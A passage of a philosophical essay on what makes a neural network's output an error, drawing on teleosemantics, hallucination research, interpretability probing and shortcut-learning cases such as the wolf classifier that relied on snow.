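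A proper function comes from selection, and training by gradient descent doesn't look much like the evolution of frogs. It adjusts a single network that has no rivals, and each change is aimed at lowering the loss, whereas mutations are not aimed at catching flies. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that teleological theories usually allow functions to arise by natural selection "or by some other similar process", so whether training can give a network a proper function depends on which similarities matter.

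Whether a thing has a function probably depends mainly on whether one of its effects explains why it is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and a network's weight may be 0.5 because raising it made the right word more probable. Suppose one office trains an email filter by generating a thousand random variations, keeping the one with the lowest loss and repeating the process. Another office uses gradient descent and happens to end up with exactly the same weights. If functions require a choice among competing copies, only the first filter has a function that it can fail to perform. It would be strange if the training method determined whether blocking a newsletter counted as an error.

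It seems reasonable to count gradient descent as setting a standard, at least for the network as a whole, even though a strict follower of Millikan could insist on copying. Copying connects a heart beating today with the past hearts that kept animals alive, and the network after each training step is largely a copy of the network before it.

It is harder to say what job training gives each part of the network. Gradient descent computes a separate slope for each weight, but every slope is of the same total loss and depends on the current values of all the other weights. One weight may end up compensating for a fault elsewhere. Training might therefore give the whole network the job of predicting text without giving any single state the job of detecting horses.

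Selection also operates on whole models. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, observes that less successful models quickly become obsolete. This is closer to natural selection in frogs, but customers and companies do the selecting. If a model's function comes from the reasons people kept it, its function is probably to please them, so it still depends on what people want.

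### Behaviour that learning has stabilised

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory of representation doesn't depend on whether gradient descent is selection. As Harding summarises it, an internal state represents something if it carries information that helps explain how the system performs a task function. A task function is a sufficiently robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. Since learning is enough by itself, a network can have a task function without having been selected over competing networks.

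Task functions are easier to identify in machines than in animals, since engineers write down the objective. But current models usually go through at least two kinds of training. They first learn to predict text, and then engineers typically adjust them to give responses that people, or other programs, rate highly. Suppose a model has read thousands of exam papers, and somebody types in an exam question. Another question is a good continuation by the standard of the first training, because in exam papers one question follows another, but it is a bad response by the standard of the second, which rewarded answers.

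There may even be a third task. If a prompt lists "hot, cold; tall, short; early", many models will print "late", although nobody trained them on that list. Harding finds it unclear whether this sort of learning within a prompt stabilises a behaviour in Shea's sense. If it does, printing "punctual" would be a failure at the task the user set; otherwise, "punctual" is only an unlikely continuation. On Shea's theory, learning can create a standard that nobody intended, but the theory needs a rule for deciding which learned behaviour a given output belongs to.

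### What a word's numbers describe

Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov developed in 2013, is a simpler network that makes it easier to see what such a standard would cover. It turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers, and adjusts the numbers so that they help predict which words occur near each other. The philosopher Fintan Mallory applied teleosemantics to Word2Vec in a talk at Umeå University.

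In Millikan's theory, a signal's meaning depends on what its consumer needed in order to succeed. Here the consumer is the step that uses a word's embedding to make a prediction, and it succeeded only when the embedding's numbers matched the contexts in which the word appears. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory (2026) argues that embeddings describe these contexts. Mallory classifies embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations, Millikan's term for signals that both describe a situation and direct a response, as the beaver's splash does.

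On this account, embeddings can be wrong about how words are used, but not about the things the words refer to. Suppose "river" appears near "bank" in 30 per cent of the places where "bank" occurs, but the embedding leads the program to expect it in only 5 per cent. The embedding is then wrong about the word "bank". If every text claimed that banks store rainwater, an embedding that matched those texts would be accurate, even though the claim is false.

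Mallory also argues that moving from one embedding to another corresponds to a change in what they represent. In a well-known example, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". If embeddings describe contexts, this arithmetic is about how people use the four words, and only indirectly about monarchs.

Someone still has to decide which contexts count. If only those in the training file count, anyone who has the file can check an embedding against it. If the embedding is about English in general, the file is only a sample, and an embedding that fits it perfectly can still be wrong. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory distinguishes what a network stores in its weights from what is represented by its activations, the temporary numbers it computes for a particular input. Either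 could be wrong without the other. The stored numbers for "bank" might correctly reflect which words usually appear near it, while the activations for "she fished from the bank" wrongly lead the program to predict words about money.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, that a representation must affect the rest of the system because of what it is about, and not merely because of its position in a statistical space. A state can correlate closely with something without representing it, as tree rings do with a tree's age. Word2Vec's predictions depend only on how the embeddings lie relative to each other, so it is doubtful whether the embeddings meet this requirement. Mallory's view implies that their positions matter precisely because they correspond to contexts. If the stricter view is right, trained numbers that fit the text badly still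 do not misrepresent it.

### A model that writes "the earth is flat"

Mallory's account implies that a network can describe words correctly while printing a falsehood about the world. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen discuss this possibility in an online dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. "Interp" is short for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks.

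When a language model writes "the earth is flat", people say it is hallucinating, the usual term for producing plausible falsehoods. Petersen thinks they are judging the model by their own understanding of the sentence, much as a false sentence on Wikipedia misrepresents the world only through its readers' understanding. By its own standard, he says, the network seems to be predicting the next token well.

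Suppose a training file includes posts from a flat-earth forum, and "flat" follows the words "as we all know, the earth is" 90 times, while "round" follows them 10 times. A model that gives "flat" a probability of 0.9 and "round" 0.1 has an average loss of about 0.33 on these examples. A model that gives "flat" 0.01 and "round" 0.99 has an average loss of about 4.15. Because training reduces loss, it strongly favours the first model, even though that model usually completes the sentence with a falsehood.

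The sentence is still false, whatever the operator wants. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) applies Millikan's account of language to the words that these models print. On this account, people keep reproducing a word partly because it serves some function, and this history determines the word's function even on occasions when it does something else. The word "flat" therefore keeps its meaning when a computer prints it, and the sentence is false just as it would be on a poster. But printing it is a mistake only if the model was supposed to print truths, and a novelist might have wanted that sentence for one of her characters.

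Wentworth offers one possible answer, based on optimisation, without committing himself to it. On this view, if training has shaped a pattern of activations to occur when horses are present, the pattern represents horses, even if it sometimes occurs when the network processes a picture of a cow at night. To find out what a pattern represents, researchers would have to study the pressures that shaped it during training as well as what it now responds to.

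Wentworth's answer suggests that a network could contain two states relevant to the flat-earth forum. Keeping track of the earth's actual shape makes text about flight times and time zones easier to predict, so training might produce a state that does this. Training might also produce a state that tracks what forum posters believe, because that makes their posts easier to predict. Both states could be correct when the network prints "flat" on the forum. If the state for the earth's shape were wrong, the network would presumably make worse predictions about flight times, and it would have made a mistake by a standard that came from training.

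There is evidence that networks can develop states of this kind. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes Othello-GPT, which researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They trained separate programs, called probes, to tell from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers edited the activations so that a square appeared to have a different colour, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. If such a state represents a square as the wrong colour, the network may predict an illegal move, which will tend to increase its loss.

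Readers of the dialogue raised two difficulties for Wentworth's answer. One pointed out that a network could recognise objects perfectly using components that respond to "horse or night cow or submarine", given enough of them in the right arrangement, so training would put no pressure on any single component to mean "horse". Another said that no training example may ever have counted against responding to cows at night. This reader suggested solving this problem, known as the disjunction problem, by appealing to future selection, so that a response is already a malfunction if it will later be selected against. But if engineers have frozen a network's weights, there may be no future selection. If they do train it again next year, whether today's output is an error would depend on a decision that nobody has made yet.

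### Whether a mistake is a failed prediction

Another reader of the dialogue replies without appealing to selection, arguing that whether someone has mistaken a cow for a horse depends on what they then expect. If they confidently expect to see a horse when they shine a torch on the animal, and they see a cow, they were wrong. If they thought brown fur and black-and-white patches equally likely, their state meant "horse or cow at night", and they made no mistake. According to this reader, activating a horse neuron is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions.

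Comparing a system's own forecasts with what happens deals with part of the disjunction problem, because the two descriptions lead to different expectations. It also makes no reference to designers or users. But this method is hard to apply to a language model. The model forecasts words, so "flat" remains a good prediction on the forum. And when the model generates text, whatever word the program picks becomes the next word, so no independent event can show that the prediction failed. One could ask what a human author would have written, but one would have to specify which author.

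The model also forecasts probabilities, and a single event rarely refutes a probability. A program that gave "horse" 0.9 and "cow" 0.1 was not clearly wrong if the animal turns out to be a cow, so one has to look at many cases together. Suppose it gives "horse" 0.9 for 100 animals seen by day, all of which are horses, and for 100 seen by night, of which 80 are. The figure is exactly right for the 200 animals overall, since 180 are horses, but it is too low by day and too high by night. Whether the forecasts are accurate therefore depends on how someone chooses to group the animals.

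Some wrong states cause no bad predictions. If Othello-GPT represents a square as the wrong colour, but that square doesn't affect which moves are legal, its prediction of the next move can still be perfect. One could reply that the error would have caused a bad prediction later in the game. That would be true of most squares, but not of one that no later move depends on. The reply works best where a state regularly affects predictions that are then checked against what comes next, as when a network is tested on existing text. A chatbot's predictions usually aren't checked this way when it is in use.

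### How predicting text leads to false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a language model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. They argue that training a model to predict text would produce such errors even if the training text contained no false statements.

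They divide a set of plausible strings of text into valid strings *V* and errors *E*. Let *p* be the distribution of the training text, which they assume contains only valid strings, and let *p̂* be the distribution of the model's output. The model's error rate is then *p̂(E)*, the probability that it writes a string in *E*.

They next turn the model into a classifier that answers the question "Is this string valid?" Half of the test strings come from *p*, and the other half are errors picked at random. The classifier answers "valid" if the model gives the string a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If err is the model's error rate and err_iiv is the share of test strings that the classifier gets wrong, then

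$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Let *A* be the set of strings that the classifier calls valid. The last term, δ, is the absolute difference between the probability of *A* in the model's output and its probability in the text the model is supposed to match, |*p̂(A)* − *p(A)*|. It measures one kind of miscalibration.

The inequality follows in a few steps:

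1. Twice the classifier's error rate equals the share of genuine text that it rejects plus the share of possible errors that it accepts.
2. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it writes accepted errors at least as often as the second share.
3. The model must write rejected strings about as often as they occur in genuine text, to within δ.
4. Rejected valid strings have low probabilities that add up to at most |*V*|/|*E*|. The rest of what the model writes from the rejected group must be errors.

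For example, suppose each possible string gives one of 365 dates as the birthday of one of 100 people, and each true statement makes up a hundredth of genuine text. There are 100 valid strings and 100 × 364 = 36,400 errors. The model has learned 80 of the birthdays. It has never seen the other 20, so for each of those people it spreads the probability evenly over all 365 dates.

The classifier accepts the 80 statements that the model has learned and rejects everything else. It misclassifies 20 per cent of the genuine half of the test and none of the other half, so err_iiv is 0.1. The value of δ is 0, because *A* has a probability of 0.8 in both distributions. By the inequality, the model's error rate is therefore at least 0.2 − 0.0027, or about 0.197. Its actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199.

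The model could avoid all these errors by writing only "I don't know", but it would then be very bad at predicting text, because the text it is supposed to match consists entirely of genuine statements about birthdays. *A* would contain only "I don't know", δ would be 1, and the inequality would no longer imply any errors. Kalai and colleagues show that training with cross-entropy loss normally keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss simply by rescaling its probabilities.

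The result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which found that models that predict text well should be expected to write falsehoods even in ideal conditions. *Innovation* (2026) restates the earlier bound as a hallucination rate, for a calibrated model, roughly equal to the missing mass, which is the total probability of facts absent from the training data. The missing mass is 0.2 in the birthday example, and it can be estimated from the share of facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in a training file occur only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only learned to predict text to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

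### Where the valid strings come from

These results assume that someone has already divided the strings into valid ones and errors. Kalai and colleagues let *E* be any set of plausible strings, and their examples of errors include misspelt greetings as well as false birthdays. If an employer put every rude sentence in *E*, and the training text contained none of them, the inequality would hold for rudeness just as it does for falsehood.

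The assumption about the training text suggests defining a valid string as one with positive probability in *p*, which would avoid relying on anyone's wishes. Kalai and colleagues mention a similar definition, on which a hallucination is a statement without a basis in the training data. But *p* also covers strings that could have appeared in the training file and did not, so the birthdays of the 20 missing people are valid. A stranger who had only the file could not distinguish those 20 true statements from the 7,280 false ones about the same people, and would need other records, such as birth certificates. Real training text also contains errors and half-truths, so a standard based on what occurs in the text differs from one based on truth, and someone has to choose between them.

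Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a case that their definition does not cover. A user asks about phones and the model describes mobile phones, but the user meant landlines. The answer is wrong only because of what the user had in mind, and the definition considers only the text of the question and answer.

A scoring rule can also determine whether guessing is a mistake. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model with no idea of somebody's birthday should still guess a date, because the guess earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it needs to be and deducting points for wrong answers. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the same guess would score about −8.97 on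 average.

They say that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, which depends on the application and its users. The date is true or false under either rule, but whether the model should have given it depends on the penalty somebody chooses. A quiz show and a registry office would reasonably choose different penalties.

### Correcting a state and watching the output

Harding tests for mistakes inside the network, starting with a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Under the test, a pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform the task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

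One of Harding's examples is a version of the language model BERT that engineers have trained further to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Someone suggests that it has treated "waltzes" as a verb, although here the word is a noun. Harding would test the suggestion as follows:

1. Train probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations, keeping those that are accurate and could plausibly resemble the way the rest of the network uses the information.
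2. Alter the activations for this sentence so that the probes move towards "noun".
3. Check that probes for other properties, such as whether a word is singular, give nearly the same answers as before.
4. See whether the output improves in a way that one would expect from the correction.

If BERT now gives "grammatical" a higher probability, the original activations misrepresented the word. Harding admits that nobody can check every plausible probe or every other property, so experiments only approximate the test, and some support its conclusions more strongly than others.

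The test does more than find correlations, because it shows that a particular state contributed to a particular failure. But someone has to supply the task, the measure of a good output and the true label for each word. Suppose a textbook publisher uses the same network to predict which sentences learners of English will reject, and most learners reject this one. Correcting the state to mark "waltzes" as a noun now makes the output worse. The activations and the grammar of the sentence have not changed, but the state no longer counts as a misrepresentation under the test.

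Harding accepts this and specifies the task instead of looking for one independent of human interpretation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that a general theory of representation should not be relative to a task. It also drops the criterion of misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves. If that is right, showing that a network contains representations would not show that any of them can be wrong.

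One could instead use the training objective as Harding's task. A stranger could then take the inputs and the measure of a good output from the training records. In another of Harding's invented examples, GPT-3 reads "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and takes "she" to be the patient, but when the sentence has "he", it takes the doctor to be unwell. Perhaps it represents doctors as male. Suppose that most doctors in its training text are men. Editing the network's state so that it favours neither sex would then make its predictions about that text worse. The original state would therefore not be a mistake by the training objective, though it would be one by the standard of a hospital that wanted accurate notes about its own staff.

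### A network found without its papers

Suppose a stranger finds a network's weights and the code to run it. When she types "The old bridge at Marn is", the network gives "stone" a probability of 0.70, "wooden" 0.25 and "iron" 0.05. She wants to know whether "stone" is an error.

Someone who looks only at a network's weights has no reason to call any output wrong. Bikić and Mukherjee (2024), in *Pragmatist Intelligence*, make the same point about hardware. They argue that right and wrong can't be measured there, and that an external objective validates a pattern of switching. They compare networks with pigeons that experimenters trained to "diagnose" breast cancer. The birds had no concept of illness, and only the experimenters' standards determined how well the birds did.

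If the network's loss is far lower on English sentences than on the same words in random order, the stranger can still infer that somebody probably trained it to predict English. But she cannot tell whether 0.70 accurately reflects its training text about the bridge or results from poor learning.

Next she finds the training file and the objective, which is cross-entropy loss. The sentence about Marn occurs 100 times in the file, ending in "wooden" 90 times and "stone" 10 times. The lowest possible average loss on these examples is about 0.33, and the network's is about 1.28. She can now say that the network falls short of its objective on this sentence. This may not be a defect, because a change that improved the prediction for Marn might have made many other predictions worse. If she asks about a bridge that the file never mentions, she has no frequencies to compare the answer with.

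Bikić and Mukherjee hold that fitting the target function becomes a network's actual goal and that solving people's problems is a side effect. On that view, the stranger has a standard that can be applied without knowing what anyone wanted. But the file shows only that a computer used the loss to adjust the weights. A lecturer who wanted to show students a badly trained network could have run the same program for a few minutes, and a loss of 1.28 would have suited that purpose.

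Finally, she finds the designers' notes. If the network is meant for a museum exhibit that imitates a guidebook from 1890, when the bridge was wooden, "stone" is a poor answer. If it is meant to answer visitors' questions, "stone" is correct because the town rebuilt the bridge in stone in 1920, even though most of the training file contradicts it.

| What the stranger has | What she can say about "stone" | What she still cannot settle |
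|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | It is the network's most probable answer | Whether anything is wrong with it |
| Training file and objective as well | It departs from the most frequent ending in the file | Whether matching the file is what the network should do |
| Notes about the 1890 guidebook | It is a bad imitation | Whether the museum still wants an imitation |
| Notes about visitors' questions, and a look at the bridge | It is true | Whether the museum would accept an answer that was right by luck |

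On the view that training sets the standard, the stranger had already found the error when she compared the losses, and she would learn from the notes only whether the museum minds it. But if the museum wants the network to answer visitors' questions, and it were trained until its loss on the sentence fell to 0.33, most visitors would get the answer that the bridge is wooden.

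## The wolf classifier that relied on snow

A network can match its training examples closely and still give museum visitors the wrong answer. The best-known case in image classification is a program for telling wolves from huskies that responded to the snow behind them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built it for *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to test LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's outputs.

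### Twenty photographs and twenty-seven students

Ribeiro and colleagues hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran each photograph through an early stage of Inception, a network Google had already trained, and trained a simple classifier on the output. Early stages of such networks mostly respond to edges, colours and patches of light, so a bright background was probably easier to detect than the shape of a muzzle. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light patch at the bottom and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

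LIME explains one output at a time. It hides different parts of a photograph, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple formula that approximates the classifier on similar pictures. The explanation consists of the parts with the most weight in the formula. In a photograph of a husky that the classifier had labelled a wolf, those parts were mostly snow.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's outputs, of which eight were right. The classifier had mislabelled a wolf without snow as "husky" and a husky in snow as "wolf". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators independently judged whether each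 student had mentioned snow or the background, and the majority judgement was used.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 (37%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 (44%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. They also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change, though probably not all of it.

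Ribeiro and colleagues write that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally", to find out whether people would notice. Later accounts often make the snow sound like an accident. A University of California, Irvine report on a talk by Singh describes a student's classifier that seemed to work at first, and Buda and colleagues write that the wolves in the training set "contingently" tended to be on snow. Retellings also tend to put the huskies on grass, though Ribeiro and colleagues specify only that there was no snow.

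The same paper also describes a classifier whose flaw was accidental. A program that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" correctly classified 94.0 per cent of the held-out messages but only 57.3 per cent of web pages on the same subjects. It had learned from clues in the messages, such as authors' names and header information, that didn't help with other texts. After somebody removed many of these clues and retrained the program, it scored 88.6 per cent on the messages and 69.0 per cent on the web pages. Many researchers had published classifiers with this flaw without realising it.

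Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad wolf classifier, yet they call its labelling of a husky as a wolf a mistake, and it would be odd to disagree. If an output were wrong only when it frustrated what the designers wanted, that label would have been a success. Similarly, a teacher who writes 7 × 8 = 54 on the board for pupils to correct has written a false sum on purpose. Anyone who thinks that errors depend on purposes therefore has to distinguish the experimenters' decision that "wolf" should mean wolf, which sets the standard, from their hope that the classifier would fall short of it.

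### Two rules that fit the same photographs

Suppose ten of the training photographs showed wolves on snow and the other ten showed huskies on grass. The table shows the outputs of a rule that labels a photograph "wolf" whenever it contains snow.

| | Snow | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| **Wolf** | Ten training photographs. Output "wolf": right about the animal and the background | No training photographs. Output "husky": wrong about the animal, right about the background |
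| **Husky** | No training photographs. Output "wolf": wrong about the animal, right about the background | Ten training photographs. Output "husky": right about the animal and the background |

On the training photographs, the rule scores 100 per cent whether category 1 means "wolf" or "snow". On photographs of wolves on grass and huskies on snow, it scores 0 per cent if category 1 means "wolf" and 100 per cent if it means "snow". A program that recognised wolves perfectly would have the opposite scores on those photographs. On the ten pictures the students saw, the rule's error rate was 20 per cent if category 1 meant "wolf" and 0 if it meant "snow".

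A test set held out from the hand-picked photographs would not have shown whether the classifier was detecting wolves or snow, because all the wolves in it would have been on snow and none of the huskies would. A stranger could infer what the labellers had in mind from the word "wolf" in the label file, but the training, like the Perceptron's, made no use of that word.

### Why no finite set of examples settles the matter

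Every finite training set has this gap. Take *n* examples (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ) in which no input has two different labels, and let *x*\* be an input not among them. Assume there are at least two categories, and let a target be any function that assigns one right category to every possible input.

1. Choose any target *f* that agrees with all *n* labels.
2. Define a second target *g* that gives the same answer as *f* for every input except *x*\*, and a different answer for *x*\*.
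3. Since *x*\* is not in the training set, *g* also agrees with all *n* labels.
4. So *f* and *g* agree on the whole training set and differ on *x*\*.

Whatever a classifier outputs for an unseen input *x*\*, some target that fits the training set makes the output right and another makes it wrong. With two categories and *m* unseen inputs, 2ᵐ targets fit. Kripke's quus is a similar alternative to addition, since it matches addition on all past sums but differs on some new ones. The frog's disjunction problem has the same source.

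The proof shows that the labels do not determine the right answer for a new photograph. It does not depend on how training works, so better training methods cannot change this result. Some other fact might still favour *f* over *g*, and *g* looks like a poor candidate because it treats one photograph as an exception for no reason. "Snow" is a more serious rival to "wolf" because it differs from "wolf" on a whole class of photographs and is a category that people already use.

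The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and others proved in several versions in the 1990s, is about averages over all targets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A target labels each kind tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 targets. If the training set covers six kinds, four targets fit the training data. Any classifier gets both unseen kinds right on one of those targets, one kind right on two, and neither right on the last, so its average error on the unseen kinds is one half.

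In its simplest exact form, the theorem assumes a finite number of inputs, two categories and one right answer for each input. Let *A* be any method that turns a labelled sample *S* into a classifier *A*(*S*). The sample leaves out at least one input, and its labels come from the target *f*\*. Let *L* be the share of inputs outside the sample that the classifier gets wrong. If *U* gives every possible target the same probability, then

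$$\mathbb{E}_{f^* \sim U}\left[L_{\bar S}(A(S))\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Always answering "wolf" would do as well on this average as any training method.

The theorems' conclusion depends mostly on weighting all targets equally. Under that weighting, nobody can learn anything, because however many bowls one has tasted, the next kind is still as likely to be tasty as not. Wolpert argued in 1996 that this was the average case. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that the theorems recommend equal weighting, but points out that rejecting it does not settle which method to use instead. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert never justified putting any probabilities on targets. They keep a weaker claim that needs no such probabilities: for any method that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such method does well.

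The theorem measures error against *f*\*, so it assumes that the right answer for every input is already fixed. It therefore doesn't prove that errors depend on what people want. The four-step proof is more useful here because it rules out the training labels alone as the source of those answers.

### Hospitals, stars and random seeds

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a similar pattern that nobody had deliberately introduced. They trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured the probability that the network gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but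 only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones. About 91 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, as did 20 per cent of those without it. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from these two sources.

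The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. But Zech and colleagues also ran a controlled test, in which they chose patients so that pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. A network trained on these patients did better on new X-rays from the two hospitals than one trained with pneumonia equally common at both, but it did no better on X-rays from Indiana. Programs for detecting COVID-19 had the same weakness. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that they lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals.

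The hospital an X-ray came from was real evidence about pneumonia, unlike the snow in the hand-picked photographs. A doctor who knows that a third of one hospital's X-rays show pneumonia ought to take that into account. Using the hospital's identity is sensible if the task is to predict the labels at these two hospitals, but not if the task is to find signs of disease in the lungs.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues grouped such cases under the term "shortcut", meaning a rule that does well on the training data and on test data from the same source but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have sorted the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were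 smaller) or by position. It learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

Geirhos and colleagues contrast shortcuts with the "intended solution", and they accept that which solution counts as intended lies "in the eye of the beholder". If they had labelled the new pictures by position, the network would have been right every time and a rule based on shape would have failed. They also describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were going by the smell of the paint. It is hard to say what the rats did wrong, since they got through the maze, but the researchers were wrong to think they were studying colour vision.

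Some definitions of a shortcut appeal to causes instead of intentions. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines shortcuts as cues that predict the label in training but are "not causally related to the target task". This test gives an answer only after somebody has chosen the target. Snow is a shortcut if the task is to find wolves, because snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, but the animal is the shortcut if the task is to find snow, because wolves don't make snow either.

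Chance can also determine which rule a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the starting coefficients and other arbitrary choices. On ordinary test pictures, the networks averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on ordinary tests. They also found that networks for diagnosing eye disease differed more on pictures from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

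This is a difficulty for the view that training sets the standard. Suppose that training on the same 20 photographs produces a rule about snow with one random seed and a rule about the animal with another. The two classifiers disagree about a husky on snow, so at most one can be right, but the labels and the objective do not determine which. Counting the seed as part of the training history would give each classifier its own standard, but that standard would be whatever the classifier ended up doing, so neither could make a mistake.

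D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the shortcut improves the training score. In one such case, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. Training favoured that rule over the one doctors wanted. If the training objective set the standard, a network that ignored the ink would be at fault.

Much larger models have the same problem. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 models on 99,392 pieces of tissue images from 34 medical centres, in which several models grouped the images more by centre than by biology. The review cautions that a model can contain information about the centre without using it. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models that handle both pictures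 and text sometimes describe objects that are not in a picture because those objects usually appear against the same background. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that scores on medical benchmarks overstate how much such models use the image, because the models rely on cues in the text. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) reports a repair that reduced several shortcuts at once in three collections of medical images.

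The method in *SPELUNKA* (2026) is designed to find spurious associations without anyone first specifying a classification task, so someone who doesn't know what a model is for could presumably use it. It might reveal that the model associates wolves with snow. But that association may help someone work out where a photograph was taken, so calling it spurious still requires some idea of the model's purpose.

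### Whether simplicity or nature favours "wolf"

Someone who wants a standard of error that doesn't depend on purposes can object that the four-step proof treats all targets equally. "Wolf" is a simple category that picks out a real kind of animal, unlike "wolf, except in this one photograph". Perhaps the right target is the simplest or most natural one that fits the labels, whatever anybody intended.

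Simplicity counts against arbitrary exceptions, but it does not favour "wolf" over "snow". How simple a rule is depends on the terms available for stating it. A zoologist needs one word for either, but for a program that receives pixels, "bright at the bottom" is a much shorter rule than any that recognises a wolf from every angle. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that a preference for simple rules is justified only relative to a chosen set of candidate rules. Wolpert likewise says that some well-known mathematical arguments for simplicity rely on an unstated assumption about which problems are likely to arise.

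A program's design makes some rules easier to learn than others, but the rule it learns easily is not necessarily the one it ought to learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, would not have learned to sort stars and moons by position. Someone who didn't know the operators' intentions could work this out from the code. But if ease of learning determined which rule was right, "snow" would have been the right answer in the wolf experiment.

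The appeal to nature is more promising. Philosophers call a group a natural kind if its members share many properties for a common underlying reason, as the atoms of an element do. What a biologist learns about digestion in a few wolves probably holds for other wolves, while photographs with pale backgrounds have little else in common. In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that past observations always fit several patterns that lead to different predictions, and he tried to identify which categories are suitable for making predictions. Natural kinds are an obvious answer, and restricting targets to them would exclude most of the 2ᵐ targets that fit a training set.

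They would not exclude "snow", though, since snow is frozen water and at least as natural a kind as the wolf. The line between wolves and huskies is less natural than it looks, since many zoologists classify dogs as a subspecies of the grey wolf, and huskies exist because people bred them. Many useful classifiers also sort things into categories that are not natural kinds, such as unwanted mail and American quarters.

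Suppose a ski resort wants a program that finds snow in webcam pictures. Its manager labels the same 20 photographs 1 if they show snow and 0 if they don't, which produces the same label file as labelling them for wolves. If the labels mean "wolf" because that is the more natural category, the resort's program makes a mistake whenever it reports snow behind a husky. Hardly anyone would accept this, and the manager would have no reason to retrain the program.

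Natural kinds are more useful once people have decided what they want to sort. If the labellers wanted to separate wolves from dogs, the right answer for a wolf on a beach is "wolf", even if none of them thought about beaches, because they meant the kind of animal and that wolf belongs to it. People who think a classifier's errors depend on what its operators intend have to explain how an intention can cover inputs that nobody considered, and natural kinds help them do so.

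### Right answers for the wrong reason

When a classifier that relies on snow labels a wolf on snow "wolf", the label is correct and doesn't add to the error rate. Buda and colleagues still classify it as an error of justification, and would do so even if the classifier kept performing well.

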